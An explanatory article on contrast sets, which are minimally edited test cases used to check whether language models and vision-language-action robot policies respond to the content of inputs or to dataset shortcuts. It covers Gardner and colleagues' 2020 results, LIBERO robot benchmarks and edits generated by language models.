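# Contrast sets for testing instruction-following robots and language models

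## What a contrast set is and what it tests

A contrast set is a small group of test cases that an evaluator makes by slightly editing an existing case, usually so that the right response changes. The method comes from natural language processing, where *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a supplement to ordinary test sets. *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) adapted it to robots that follow instructions given in words. In both fields, contrast sets test whether a system responds to what the instruction or scene contains, or only to patterns that happen to give the right answers on its benchmark.

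Many such robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes a language model that only picks from a menu of existing skills. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to output robot actions directly. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a different design, in which an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. A contrast set needs only the inputs and the resulting behaviour,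 so it can test any of these controllers, which roboticists call policies.

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a bowl, a ramekin, a plate and a stove on it, and is given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The objects come from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks that *LIBERO* (2023) introduced. In one trial, meaning one run of the policy from a set starting scene under one instruction, the arm puts the bowl on the plate. This single success doesn't show whether the instruction affected the arm's movement. If every demonstration at this table ended with the bowl on the plate, the camera image alone would be enough to produce the movement. A real example is LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's task suites. All ten instructions that *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) lists for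 it end with the black bowl on the plate, and only the bowl's starting place differs. Changing "plate" to "stove" in the instruction would show whether the policy uses the instruction or relies on the image alone.

### Why a random test set can mislead

Researchers usually test a learned system on a random test set, whose cases come independently from the same distribution as the training data ("i.i.d."). They collect a dataset, shuffle it and hold part of it back. The model's score on that part is a sound estimate of how it will do on more data of the same kind. But anything the collectors left out is missing from both the training and test data. Gardner and colleagues call such an omission a systematic gap, and a model can exploit it without lowering its test score.

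Their main illustration is SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second one (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the entailment examples, in training or test data, though they often appear in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues discovered this pattern and explain it in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). A worker who needs a contradiction quickly can write that somebody is sleeping, which contradicts any activity, and the cats probably come from the many captions about dogs. An entailed hypothesis can also contain these words. "A cat is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is sleeping",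 but SNLI has hardly any such pairs, so testing on it would rarely expose a model that treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

To test how well such cues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. To find out whether stronger models use this shortcut, they split the test set according to whether the classifier had answered correctly. The best of three models given both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on the cases the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. This gap is good evidence that the model relies on the cues, though a model that scores 72.7% on the remaining cases clearly uses the premise too.

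Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose that a word carries no information about the label by itself, so that half of the unbiased examples containing it are positive and half are negative. Whenever the writer comes across a negative example with the word in it, the writer throws it away with probability r and draws another. The positives all survive, and a fraction 1 − r of the negatives do, so the share of positives among the surviving examples with that word is

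1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, two thirds of them are positive. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. A bigger dataset only makes the bias easier to learn, and a model that has learned it scores higher on a test set from the same writer. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not obviously help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI without seeing the premises reached 72% accuracy on SNLI's own test cases and 88% on cases written by GPT-4.

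For robots, the gap lies in which tasks are paired with which scenes. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a scene usually permits many tasks, but the people who record demonstrations cover only a few of them. When they removed the instruction from LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. The LIBERO-Goal suite serves as a control because its scene stays fixed and its tasks differ mainly in their wording, so the image cannot reveal the task. No model got above about 10% on that suite without an instruction. These results show that most of LIBERO hardly requires an instruction, but they do not prove that the policies ignore one when they have it.

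### The definition

Gardner and colleagues start from a pivot x, a case from the original test set with a known right answer. They then assume a distance function d, which measures how far an edited input x′ lies from x, and a small threshold ε. All inputs within the threshold, each paired with its own right answer y′, make up the local decision boundary around x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

The word "boundary" is slightly odd here, since it normally means the surface between two labels. Sentences do not form a continuous space that such a surface could divide, so the definition uses the labelled region instead. The definition depends on the true answers, not on the output of the model under test.

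A contrast set C(x) is any sample of examples from that region, usually ones whose answer y′ differs from the pivot's answer y. A model shows contrast consistency on the set if its prediction ŷ equals y′ for every member. Across a dataset, contrast consistency is the share of sets that the model gets entirely right. In the reported scores, the pivot counts as a member of its set.

The definition leaves d open, and in practice Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. An ideal formula for d would put every input with the same right answer as the pivot closer to it than any input with a different one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new input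 perfectly by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour. So no measure of edit size is enough to establish the right answer to an edited case, and someone who can do the task has to supply it.

Contrast sets use small edits because these leave misleading cues in place. Suppose an editor rewrites a premise so that it entails a hypothesis containing the word "sleeping". A model that relies on that word will still predict "contradiction", and will now be wrong. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested such edits on SNLI. A model trained on 500,000 original examples scored 90.4% on original test cases but 54.3% on cases with a revised premise. It scored 74.3% when editors revised the hypothesis instead, which disturbed the cues themselves.

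In NLVR2, a visual reasoning dataset, a model receives two images and a sentence and must determine whether the sentence is true. One pivot has the true sentence that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one of the images. Gardner and colleagues made three separate edits to the sentence, changing the dogs to cats, two dogs to three, and similar colours to different ones. For a fourth edit, they kept the original sentence but substituted a similar photograph that makes it false. The correct answer to all four edited cases is "false". A model that has learned to answer "true" whenever chow dogs face each other will pass the pivot and fail at least some of the others. A model that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 80% on the five cases, but its contrast consistency is zero because it gets the pivot wrong.

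Failing a contrast set shows that some of the model's answers around the pivot are wrong, but passing doesn't show that they are all right, because C(x) is only a sample of the edits annotators could have written. When the method was new, strong models scored up to about 25 points lower on the edited cases than on the original tests, across ten language datasets.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Contrast sets are nearly the reverse of adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. In a typical contrast set, edits to the input change the right answer, and the error to look for is an unchanged model answer. An adversarial example alters the input so that the model's answer changes even though the right answer is still the same. Attackers commonly search for whatever fools a particular model, whereas Gardner and colleagues want editors to work without looking at model outputs, so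 that the set is not tailored to one model's quirks.

Tramèr and colleagues call the two errors excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, and they found that reducing the first can worsen the second. They took a classifier for handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no pixel change within a stated bound could alter its answer. They then edited images by hand, within the same bound, so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 12% of these images. That percentage will not carry over to kitchen instructions, but the reason for it is general. A model that has become insensitive to small changes will also miss the small changes that matter.

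Paraphrase tests have a related limitation, which is that a policy that ignores its instruction altogether will pass every one, provided that it does the task at all. A paraphrase test rewords the input and requires the same response, so it is one case of what Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an invariance test. Such tests do find real faults. Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, reports that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". But only an edit that changes the right action can expose a policy that ignores its instruction. Ribeiro and colleagues also have a directional test, which is closer to such an edit. In one case they appended insults to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that the predicted sentiment did not become more positive. One commercial system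 failed in 34.6% of cases.

Evaluators can also write a challenge set from scratch to test a particular difficulty, such as negation. This gives them control over phenomena that are rare in the original data, but they have to invent much of the material. It also makes failures harder to interpret, because the new sentences may be unlike anything in the training data. That explanation is much less plausible when a model passes the pivot and fails a copy that differs by one word. Challenge sets and contrast sets overlap, since several older challenge sets also used minimal edits. Gardner and colleagues added the practice of grouping the edits around a case from an existing test set and scoring the group as a whole.

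The robotics version is broader than the original. Anwar and colleagues describe a test case by its instruction, its scene and the required behaviour, and they allow edits to the instruction or the scene that either change that behaviour or preserve it. At the example table, changing the instruction to "put the bowl on the stove" changes the behaviour, as does moving the plate to the other side while keeping the instruction the same. Rewording the instruction as "set the bowl down on the plate" preserves it. A robot contrast set can therefore include paraphrase tests, which makes sense because a robot can fail to change its behaviour when it should, or change it when it shouldn't. A robot's average score over edited cases is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of each kind of edit, because a policy that always carries the bowl to the plate's usual spot will pass all the rewordings.

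### Within the task and beyond it

The same edits can test a model within the task a dataset was meant to represent or on challenges outside it, and papers do not always state which is intended. Gardner and colleagues want to fill gaps within the task. They tell editors to keep to phenomena already in the original test set, since the purpose is "not to introduce new challenges". Anwar and colleagues take the same position for robots. They assume that the test set represents the domain well, expect edits to stay inside that domain, and do not aim to estimate performance outside it. They work with block pushing and indoor navigation, and leave out pick-and-place tasks like the bowl and the plate because they consider the scope for edits too small.

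Later benchmarks built on LIBERO use similar edits to test policies on situations outside their training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks except for shifts in object position too small to notice. They follow the 2020 definition by setting a distance measure and an upper limit for each kind of edit, but they raise the limits until objects stand well away from their trained positions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies seven kinds of change to produce 10,030 tasks. Fang and colleagues keep LIBERO's scene layouts and assign new instructions, choosing tasks that the fine-tuning demonstrations covered little or not at all.

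If a policy fails on an edit that stays within what it was trained to do, its benchmark score overstated the ability it was meant to measure, but if the edit goes outside that training, the score may have been accurate and the failure shows how little the policy generalises. Whether an edit is inside or outside depends on the training data as much as on the edit. LIBERO-Goal includes both "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" among its ten tasks, so swapping one instruction for the other is an inside edit for a policy trained on that suite. The same swap is an outside edit for a policy trained only on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task ends with the bowl on the plate. "Put the ramekin on the plate" is even further from that policy's training, because the ramekin serves only as a landmark for finding the bowl.

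This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with language datasets, since any competent speaker can say what entailment is, and SNLI was plainly meant to be about entailment. But a robot's intended task is whatever its builders say it is. The ramekin instruction is a fair test if they claim that the robot follows instructions, but not if they claim only that it has ten household skills. Evaluators should therefore decide which claim they are testing before making the first edit.

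## Writing contrast sets by hand

Linguists compared nearly identical items long before language models existed. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English speakers treat p and b as separate sounds. Linguists call this a minimal pair, and Kenneth Pike taught the technique in *Phonemics*, a 1940s handbook on devising writing systems for unwritten languages. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test for computers based on the same principle. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Other researchers later wrote minimal pairs to test machine translation, the grammatical knowledge of language models, and gender bias. Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to ten datasets that already had test sets, and turned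 it into a procedure that other dataset builders could follow.

### The procedure

*Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets*, a 2020 preprint by Gardner and 25 co-authors, describes a method that starts with a list of the phenomena the dataset should test. For a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the list might include the attachment of prepositional phrases and the scope of "and". The editors then sample pivots from the test set, change each one slightly according to the list, and work out the correct answer again. They tag every edit with its phenomenon so they can count errors by type. Members of the team then answer a sample of the original and edited cases. If they do much worse on the edited cases, the edits may be ambiguous, mislabelled or harder, and a model's lower score on them would prove little.

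Some datasets have no obvious list of abilities to test. BoolQ, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google on many topics, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. The editors who wrote its contrast set changed whatever adjective, entity or event would reverse the answer. One original question was whether the athlete Deion Sanders ever won a World Series. He played in the 1992 Series without winning it, so replacing "win" with "play in" changes the answer from no to yes. A model that fails on such edits has clearly misread something, but the edits are so varied that its error rate is hard to connect to any particular ability.

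Relabelling needs more than one person. For PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against debatable claims, one annotator negated each claim, for example changing the question of whether we should live in space to whether we should drop that ambition. Two other annotators then judged whether each argument supported or opposed the new claim. This guards against mistakes by the editor, who will naturally believe that an edit written to reverse an answer did so.

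### Edits to passages, pictures and sentences

DROP is a reading comprehension dataset that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic over Wikipedia paragraphs about American football games, census results and wars. Its crowd workers left patterns that make many questions easier than they look. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. Questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, and a large share of the questions need only one step of reasoning.

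The editors made three kinds of edit. They added reasoning steps, mainly by applying the multi-step patterns of the football questions to the other passages. They inverted comparisons, changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", and also changed some questions from how many countries did something to which countries did. They also reordered events. One passage reports that the Spanish retook Bahia from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn, and the question asks which happened first. The editor moved the fighting at Cadiz to the previous winter but left it second in the text. A model that picks the event mentioned first gets the pivot right but the edited case wrong.

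The editors sometimes reordered the two events in the question or the passage without changing the dates, so the answer stayed the same. These behaviour-preserving edits also catch a model that relies on word order.

For NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, annotators could change either the sentence or a picture. Sentence edits mostly altered a quantity, an object or a property, such as changing "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog". For picture edits, annotators searched the web for a freely licensed photograph that was close to the original but changed the answer. Suppose the sentence is "There are more dogs on the left than on the right", and the photographs show two dogs and one dog. Replacing the right-hand photograph with one of two dogs adds just enough dogs to make the sentence false. However, the new photograph also has different dogs, lighting and background,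 so a failure after a picture swap is harder to attribute to the count than a failure after a one-word edit.

The parsing edits are the most tightly controlled. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" attaches to "ate", whereas in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to "spaghetti". An annotator found real sentences with this ambiguity and rewrote only the noun phrase after the preposition. "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" became "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", which moves the attachment from "talks" to "demanded". The attachment moved from verb to noun in 75 of the 150 pairs and from noun to verb in the other 75. A parser that always attached the phrase to the verb, or always to the noun, would therefore get exactly one sentence right in every pair.

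### Who should write the edits, and when

Gardner and colleagues want the people who built a dataset to write its contrast sets. These people know best what the dataset should test and which edits would fall outside that scope, and they may find this hard to explain to crowd workers. Writing the edits also takes little work compared with building the dataset. One worry is that the builders overlooked the systematic gaps the first time, and their contrast sets will also miss any phenomenon they never thought of.

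There is also direct evidence that crowd workers can do the job. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $0.65 for each IMDb film review they rewrote to reverse its sentiment, which took about five minutes. The researchers rejected only about 2% of the revisions, but they had to inspect every review by hand over four weeks. Sentence pairs from SNLI were more trouble. Three other workers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Across both datasets, the project involved 713 workers and cost $10,778.

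The 2020 study allows a fairly direct comparison with the crowd's edits, because its experts edited the same 488 IMDb test reviews and it used the same model setup and training data. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 93.2% on the original reviews and 88.3% on the crowd's edits. In the experts' experiment, it scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits. Gardner and colleagues call the two results very similar and conclude that crowdsourcing may work for tasks that are easy to explain. This seems about right for sentiment, but the experts' edits may have been somewhat harder. BERT's score fell by 9.6 points on them, compared with 4.9 on the crowd's, and it got about 20 fewer edited reviews right.

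Some of that extra difficulty may come from untidy edits, though. In one example from Gardner and colleagues, the editor changed "the greatest film I saw in 2002" to "the most horrendous film" but left in a closing remark that praises the film's freedom of speech. Real reviews are often mixed like this, but it's not clear that a model is bad at sentiment analysis if it's uncertain how to classify one.

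Gardner and colleagues recommend publishing contrast sets together with the dataset. If they are added later, researchers have already designed models around the old test set and drawn conclusions from it, and the editors know what current models get wrong, which can influence their choices. Publishing early also makes the builders commit in advance to what would count as success. However, late editors can use what researchers have since learned about the dataset. SNLI appeared in 2015, and Gururangan and colleagues described the words that hint at its labels in 2018, so a contrast set written at release could easily have missed them. Gardner and colleagues wrote all ten of their own sets for datasets that were already public, and they consider late contrast sets better than none.

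Gardner and colleagues are strict about keeping models out of the editing, so that a contrast set does not target one model's quirks. Two of the ten datasets, DROP and Quoref, had originally been built by using an existing model to filter out questions it could already answer. Gardner and colleagues do let editors try a baseline model on a few early edits, to see which phenomena are worth their time, as long as they keep these trials separate from the real annotation.

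Many edits written under this rule expose no errors. BERT passed 84% of the expert IMDb edits, so an editor who only wanted a collection of failures would have wasted most of the effort. But an evaluator needs those passes to measure how often a model fails. If editors keep only the cases a model got wrong, its score on them can't be used to estimate its failure rate on similar edits in general.

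The last choice is whether to write the edits by hand or generate them with a program. A program can easily swap in synonyms or produce paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back. Edits that change the right answer are harder to automate, because supplying the new answer usually takes a system that can already do the task. Gardner and colleagues therefore suggest automating the easy edits and saving people's time for the ones that change the answer.

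Their argument is weaker for edits with a predictable effect. Swapping "before" and "after" in a simple sentence reverses the order of events whatever the sentence is about. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) criticises an earlier system, which built contrast sets from modular grammatical rules, for limited coverage and little linguistic variety. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) uses graph mining instead of writing to build contrast sets for multiple-choice questions, partly to avoid the biases of model-generated text. Language models that can do the task are now common, which removes much of the original objection to automatic editing, but researchers still use the experts' work for comparison. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), for instance, compares model-written edits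 with the expert IMDb set.

### The 2020 experiment

For each of the ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues took a model that performed at or near the best of the time and trained it on the original training data. They then scored it on the original test set, on the edited cases alone, and on whole contrast sets including the pivot. Most of the models were pretrained networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards.

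| Dataset | Task | Edited cases | Sets | Model | Score on original test | Score on edited cases | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 994 | 479 | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 488 | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events in news articles | 401 | 239 | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
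| UD English | Attachment of prepositional phrases | 150 | 150 | Biaffine parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Arguments for or against a claim | 217 | 217 | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic and sorting | 947 | 623 | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Reading that depends on resolving pronouns | 700 | 415 | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a text about causes to a new situation | 974 | 974 | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
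| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 339 | 70 | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 646 | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Most of the scores are percentages of plain accuracy, but DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, and ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match. The sets also differ in size and in how hard their editors tried to make them. The table therefore doesn't show whether, for example, pronouns are harder for models than photographs. Comparisons are more useful within a row, where every model did worse on the edited cases, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The consistency scores are lower still, partly because a model has to get several answers right at once.

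The parsing result is the most revealing. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark, and that score gives no sign of a problem with prepositional phrases. On the 150 pairs, the percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edited sentences and 26 pairs with both correct, so the parser got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs, or 76%. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to a fixed preference. Given "demanded talks with", the parser attaches "with" to either "demanded" or "talks", depending on which it associates more strongly with "with", and the rest of the phrase has little effect. Each such three-word sequence is rare, so a random test set would seldom contain the same one with both attachments, and the preference would go unnoticed.

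The editors chose difficult sentences. The parser scored 64.7% on the original versions, compared with about 79% on the same measure for all prepositions in the test data. The difficulty of the sentences explains the low starting score, but not the further drop after the edits or the many pairs in which the parser got only one version right.

To check whether the edited cases were simply harder, members of the team tested themselves on four of the datasets. They answered at least 100 original cases from each and one edited version of every case. They scored 94.3% on the original IMDb cases and 93.9% on the edited ones, 91.5% and 90.3% on PERSPECTRUM, and 76.0% and 73.0% on ROPES. Model scores fell much more on IMDb and ROPES, and also fell more on PERSPECTRUM.

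The Quoref result is less clear. Human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, a loss of 6.8 points, while the model lost 15.1. With samples of this size, the human loss could be chance, but it could also mean that nearly half of the model's loss came from harder or noisier questions. Unfortunately, the check left out DROP and MC-TACO, where the models lost the most. Adding reasoning steps to a DROP question could well make it harder for people too.

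Gardner and colleagues tagged 100 of the DROP edits by type, which gives a little evidence about whether the loss came from extra difficulty. MTMSN scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on inverted ones and 47.3 on those with reordered events. If extra difficulty explained most of the loss, the model should have scored lowest on the questions with added steps, but it scored highest on them. It seems to have relied on the order in which events appear, which is one of the patterns the editors set out to break. The sample contained only 38 questions with added steps and 25 with reordered events, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

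The team learned much less from the tags for MATRES, the news dataset. The model got 66.5% of cases right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentioned the events, and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction, such as "once" to "before". Gardner and colleagues read this as a relative strength, but with roughly 200 cases of one type and 100 of the other, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Evaluators who want to compare phenomena need to plan for enough edits of each type before starting. Tagging in advance makes this possible and removes the temptation to invent categories after seeing the errors.

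### How long the work takes

Gardner and colleagues estimate that most of their datasets took one to three minutes per edited case, or about 17 to 50 hours for a thousand cases. Parsing took up to 15 minutes per case because few sentences in the test data allowed the right kind of change, and for each one that did, the annotator had to find a natural-sounding noun phrase and redo the grammatical annotation around it. At 15 minutes each, a thousand cases would take 250 hours, and the team stopped at 150 cases.

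Their records for individual datasets show more variation than the summary suggests. DROP took about 16 hours for 947 edited questions and MC-TACO about 12 hours for 646, or roughly a minute per question. MATRES and ROPES took closer to four minutes per example. IMDb took about 70 hours for 588 reviews (100 of them for validation), or seven minutes per review. These totals include both writing and checking the edits, which probably explains part of the difference. Longer texts also take more time, since reversing a film review means finding every sentence that reveals the reviewer's opinion. For NLVR2, annotators spent about 30 seconds on a sentence edit and two minutes on a picture.

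An evaluator planning new contrast sets could start from these figures, but should plan the work around the number of sets as well as the number of edited cases. BoolQ has 339 edited questions in 70 sets, so its consistency score of 59.0% is based on only 70 observations, and a different sample of pivots could easily have changed it by ten points. Using the same labour to write fewer edits for each of more pivots would have given a steadier score but tested each pivot less thoroughly.

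### Newer models on the same sets

Nobody appears to have published scores on these ten sets for models released in 2025 or 2026. The later evidence is patchy and mostly concerns two of the sets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, included the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb because few other datasets had any, and kept only the edits that change the answer. Its robustness score for BoolQ takes the worst result across misspellings, formatting changes and contrast sets, so a low score may be due to misspellings or formatting changes instead of the contrast sets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tested models of many sizes, including some with over ten billion parameters, and found that contrast sets still exposed significant gaps, which increasing model size alone did not close.

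Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, report the most recent scores. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86.7% of the edited BoolQ questions correctly and classified 98.5% of the edited IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 71.1% and 84.2% for the models of 2020. Some of this gain is surely progress, but the two tests are different. Guldimann and colleagues put the original case and its correct answer into the prompt, then asked about the edited version. Since the edited version always has the opposite answer, a model that guesses the pattern can score well without reading the passage.

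The same prompt can also hurt a model that tends to repeat the answer it has just seen. Mistral-7B scored 12% on the IMDb edits, where guessing would give about 50%, and Llama 3-70B, a far more capable model, scored only 54%. The prompt itself probably caused many of these errors, since Llama 3-70B is unlikely to be that bad at telling a good review from a bad one.

A proper rerun would present each case separately, as the 2020 study did, and would cost very little. AllenNLP, the language research project at the Allen Institute for AI, distributes the edited data for all ten datasets. The main obstacle is that the data is old enough that recent models may have seen the edited cases and their answers during training.

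## Generating and checking edits with language models

Gardner and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that automating edits that change the right answer usually takes a model that can already do the task. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) used rules instead, generating contrast sets for natural language inference from a hand-built grammar of English. The program parses a sentence into a representation of its syntax and meaning, alters that representation by one of seven rules, and generates a new sentence from the result. A separate set of rules supplies the new answer. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but when the program changes the premise to "Alice may be driving a car", the rules label the pair neutral.

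The grammar could transform only 19.7% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, and the new answers were often doubtful. Three experts agreed with 92% of the answers for edits meant to preserve the original answer, but only 76% for edits meant to change it. One rule treats events at different times as compatible, yet "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". The language model RoBERTa scored 5.4% on pairs from a similar dataset with the premise in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past, and 99.1% after training on the program's edits. Since experts accepted only about three quarters of the changed answers, RoBERTa's near-perfect score probably means that it learned the program's rules, including their mistakes.

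A large language model can edit almost any sentence, but the 2020 objection still applies. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) found that a model's skill at a task limits the quality of its edits for that task. An evaluator can check this skill with little effort by scoring the model on the original test set before using it to write edits. The same paper found that GPT-3.5 produced some new answers more often than others when the prompt left the answer open, so the edited cases were unbalanced. The prompt should therefore specify the new answer.

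### A working pipeline

*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* describes a pipeline that starts with 500 random SNLI test cases for each of the three labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the hypothesis of each case twice, once for each of the other two labels, and leaves the premise unchanged. This gives 3,000 edited cases covering six kinds of label change.

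The prompt for turning an entailment into a contradiction contains the premise, the original hypothesis, and a statement that the premise entails the hypothesis. The model must write a new hypothesis that directly and obviously contradicts the premise, making only the necessary changes and keeping the topic and language as close as possible to the original. It must return only the new sentence. Generating all 3,000 cases took 90 minutes, or less than two seconds each.

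The pipeline ends with a manual review of a random 10% of the edits. The sampled edits were judged good enough to drop a planned check of the rest with an inference model, but the paper doesn't report the number of errors.

ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained network, scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the edits. Adding the 3,000 edits to SNLI's 550,000 training examples raised its score on them to 90.6%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the network had trained on those same cases. On a second batch of generated edits, which is a fairer test, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%, while the score on the original test set barely changed. Retraining corrected 4.7% of the second batch and introduced errors in another 1.7%, mostly on neutral cases. For instance, the retrained network labeled it an entailment that boys playing with Legos are developing their spatial reasoning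 skills.

The 5.8-point drop may understate the network's reliance on shortcuts. Asking for an obvious contradiction makes the new label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the case easier. Rewriting only the hypothesis can also remove misleading cues, since most of SNLI's are in the hypotheses. Gemini may add new words that give away the label. An evaluator can check for these by training a classifier on the edited hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the crowd-written ones.

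Asking a model for a small edit can also make the edit more likely to fail. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit a description of a person so that their own prediction of that person's income would change. They succeeded 97% of the time with no limit on the edit, but 36% of the time when the prompt asked for a minimal one. Because the edits targeted the models' own predictions, these figures don't carry over to edits that change the correct answer, but the conflict between keeping an edit small and making it work probably does. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), three researchers judged that 90.2% of the model-written edits meant to damage a paper's argument did so, but only 79.4% were minimal.

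### Edits by linguistic level

A prompt that asks only for a new label produces a mixture of edits, which makes errors as hard to interpret as those on the BoolQ set. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate GPT-4o prompt for each of 17 kinds of linguistic change. These cover spelling, punctuation, word formation, sentence structure, meaning, style and dialect. For example, "Everyone loves dogs" can become "evryone loves dogs", "dogs are loved by everyone" or "no one loves dogs".

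A program first discards any edit that changes more characters than expected. For the four classification tasks, crowd workers then check the remaining edits in two stages. They first see the original, the edited text and the instruction, and judge whether the edit follows the instruction and reads fluently. They then answer the edited case without knowing the original answer, and the correct answer is taken from their responses instead of from the prompt. The team drops cases that workers mark "neutral" or "not sure".

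First-stage rejections varied a great deal with the kind of edit:

| Edit | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Casual style | 7% |
| Singaporean English | 14% |
| Added conjunction | 16% |
| Active to passive | 24% |
| Negation | 27% |
| Discourse markers such as "because" | 37% |
| Compound word | 39% |
| Swapped roles ("Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob") | 41% |
| Word with a prefix or suffix | 50% |

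GPT-4o was more reliable at rewriting a whole text in another style than at replacing one word with a word of a specified form. An evaluator who wants 100 usable edits of each kind would therefore need to generate about 110 style edits and 200 word-formation edits.

The second stage shows that an evaluator can't infer the new answer from the kind of edit. Negating a sentence in a film review changed its sentiment in only 53% of cases, so a pipeline that assumed every negation reverses the sentiment would have mislabelled almost half of those edits. Swapping two people's roles changed whom a pronoun referred to in 82% of cases, but changed whether a line contradicted the preceding dialogue in 33%.

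Otmakhova and colleagues checked the edits to mathematics problems themselves. In a problem asking for the number of blue birds in some trees, GPT-4o had replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat". They rejected this edit because nobody can know whether sprat birds are blue. They kept another that inserted "not" into a statement about how many pupils played on a school team, and changed the answer. The crowd work for the classification tasks cost €7,233, about one euro per edit kept.

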